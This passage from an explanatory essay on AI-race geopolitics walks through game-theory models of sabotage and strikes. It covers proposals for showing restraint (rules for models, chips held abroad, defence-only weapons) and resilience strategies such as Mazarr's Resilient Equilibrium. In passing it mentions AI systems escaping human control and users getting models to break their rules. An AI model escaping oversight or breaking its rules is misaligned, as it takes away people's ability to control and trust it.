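If strikes are possible, A and B each do best by striking, regardless of what the other does. Each then gets a payoff of 1, less than under mutual sabotage. Root also found that preemptive strikes made the rivalry less stable, as did "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might bring.

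Repeating the game made matters worse in Root's models too. This is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish each other later. One possible reason is that a country that wins a race to AGI may no longer have to fear punishment.

In Root's models, shared dangers such as AI systems with the wrong goals can make cooperation possible. China might take such dangers seriously, according to IAPS, because an American superintelligence outside human control would be no better for China than American domination.

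Suppose that, in the invented example, any sabotage or strike lowers both countries' payoffs by an extra 3, because frightened governments hide their work and neglect safety. If B leaves A alone, A now gets 4 by leaving B alone and only 3 by striking, so peace can last. But if A expects B to strike, it still does better by striking. A should therefore hold back only if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to hold back too. If the shared loss rises from 3 to 5, a 25 per cent chance is enough.

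Katzke and Futerman (2024) called the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma of this kind. They concluded that governments could cooperate to control its development, because each would prefer cooperation to a race if it expected the other to cooperate. However, the example assumes that hostility increases the shared danger. If the danger came mainly from a reckless project that nobody restrained, sabotage might reduce the danger, and cooperation would require both countries to limit their own work.

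### How a leader could promise restraint

A country about to gain a decisive strategic advantage could try to show that it would not use that advantage to destroy other countries' independence. This is an extreme case of the commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make such a promise believable.

In the model, the leading country knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The leader tries to signal restraint, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose that a preventive war would reduce the leader's payoff by 20, and that exploiting its advantage would add 100 to an aggressive leader's payoff and nothing to a restrained leader's.

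The leader cannot prove its good intentions by spending money in advance. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war would also let it gain the 100 later. The aggressive leader can therefore match any payment a restrained leader would make. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it has to be at least 100. With a penalty of 60, an aggressive leader would still gain 40 by breaking its word.

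Real penalties may also become ineffective. A sum that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and other countries might be too weak to collect it. An aggressive government could also replace a restrained one, or the same leaders could change their minds once they had the power.

Patell and Guest described several ways around these problems:

- **Rules for AI models.** Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. This would be fairly easy to begin, but users can often get models to break their rules, and anyone with full access to a model can cheaply retrain it. The rival would also have to believe that no secret model lacked the rule.
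- **Chips held abroad.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to capture the chips as it attacked its rival, but it would then have to succeed in two places at once.
- **Weapons that work only in defence.** Engineers could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or missiles that disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace. Such weapons would have to make up a large part of the arsenal. Both sides would also have an incentive to fool the sensors, although a lock that depends only on location would be harder to fool than one that has to recognise an attack.

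The last two proposals are speculative, and Patell and Guest thought the United States was very unlikely to accept such limits today. Congress could more easily demand a say before any first strike. But a 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted more than a week or was expected by the president to last that long. An automated attack might meet neither condition.

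Hendrycks and Khoja argued that no country could trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence. Patell and Guest replied that partial reassurance may be enough, because a country deciding whether to attack is uncertain about much else. If it considers subjugation ten times as bad as a war that would certainly prevent it, it should attack when it thinks the chance of subjugation is above 10 per cent. If it sees an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States will gain one and an even chance that the United States would exploit it, the chance of subjugation is 12.5 per cent. Lowering only the last estimate to 30 per cent reduces that chance to 7.5 per cent, below the threshold for attack.

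This argument is persuasive if a rival is unsure what to expect, but weak if it is already convinced that the United States means to dominate it. Some signals could also backfire. If Washington announced new limits on secret AI weapons, for instance, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were close.

### Making attack less useful

Michael Mazarr, one of MAIM's critics at RAND, sets out an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to produce new weapons. If he is right, no single breakthrough would force a country to choose between war and subjugation. He worries more about a series of smaller dangers, such as terrorists making pathogens or AI systems escaping control, which countries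 could not prevent by bombing each other's data centres.

Mazarr calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also try to learn as much as possible about foreign programmes and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Above all, it would disperse, conceal and protect its data centres, and prepare society to keep functioning after an attack or accident. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and that MAIM reverses this logic by encouraging both sides to threaten to strike first.

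*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposed a similar approach, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever country leads and to leave the government with as many options as possible, rather than to win or slow the race.

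These strategies conflict with MAIM, which requires data centres to remain vulnerable. Protecting data centres would make it harder to stop a country from seeking dominance if superintelligence could bring it suddenly. But if power shifts gradually, leaving them vulnerable would mainly give each side a reason to fear attack. The choice between these approaches therefore depends heavily on Mazarr's forecast, which nobody can yet confirm. He acknowledged that leaders who expected a sudden shift might act dangerously even if they were wrong.

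Concealing data centres would also make it harder for each side to follow the other's progress. If a country suddenly began moving its data centres underground to protect them, its rival might be tempted to attack before the work was finished. The country could reduce this risk by strengthening its sites gradually or by agreeing with its rival that both would strengthen their sites together.

### Which danger each proposal addresses

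In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller divided the ways to prevent an attack into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial makes an attack less likely to succeed, punishment harms the attacker afterwards, and reassurance makes an attack seem less necessary. Hardened data centres are a form of denial, and the ability to retaliate is a form of punishment. Patell and Guest relied on reassurance, while Mazarr combined all three. MAIM also uses denial, but to make the AI project fail rather than to make an attack on the project fail.

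| Proposal | The danger it mainly addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | The shift in power and its speed | A government may act on poor intelligence and start a crisis |
| Abecassis's earlier limits | The shift in power, and uncertainty about how near it is | Governments may refuse to give up the benefits of advanced AI |
| Patell and Guest's restraint | Uncertainty about how the leader would use its power | The leader may change its mind once nobody can stop it |
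| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | Uncertainty, and pressure to attack early in a crisis | Progress may be too sudden for promises and preparation to help |
| Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout | The military effects of a shift, and pressure to act in a crisis | Defences may not keep up with new weapons |

Resilience has the strongest case as a first step, because it would also help against accidents and terrorists and does not require a government to predict when superintelligence will arrive. It would do less to reassure a country that expected to fall permanently behind. Such a country might still want limits on AI development or believable promises from the leading country.

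Governments would also need a way to talk if an AI project failed and its owner suspected sabotage. A direct link like the Cold War hotline would let the suspected government deny responsibility, but its denial would be hard to believe if it was known to practise covert sabotage.
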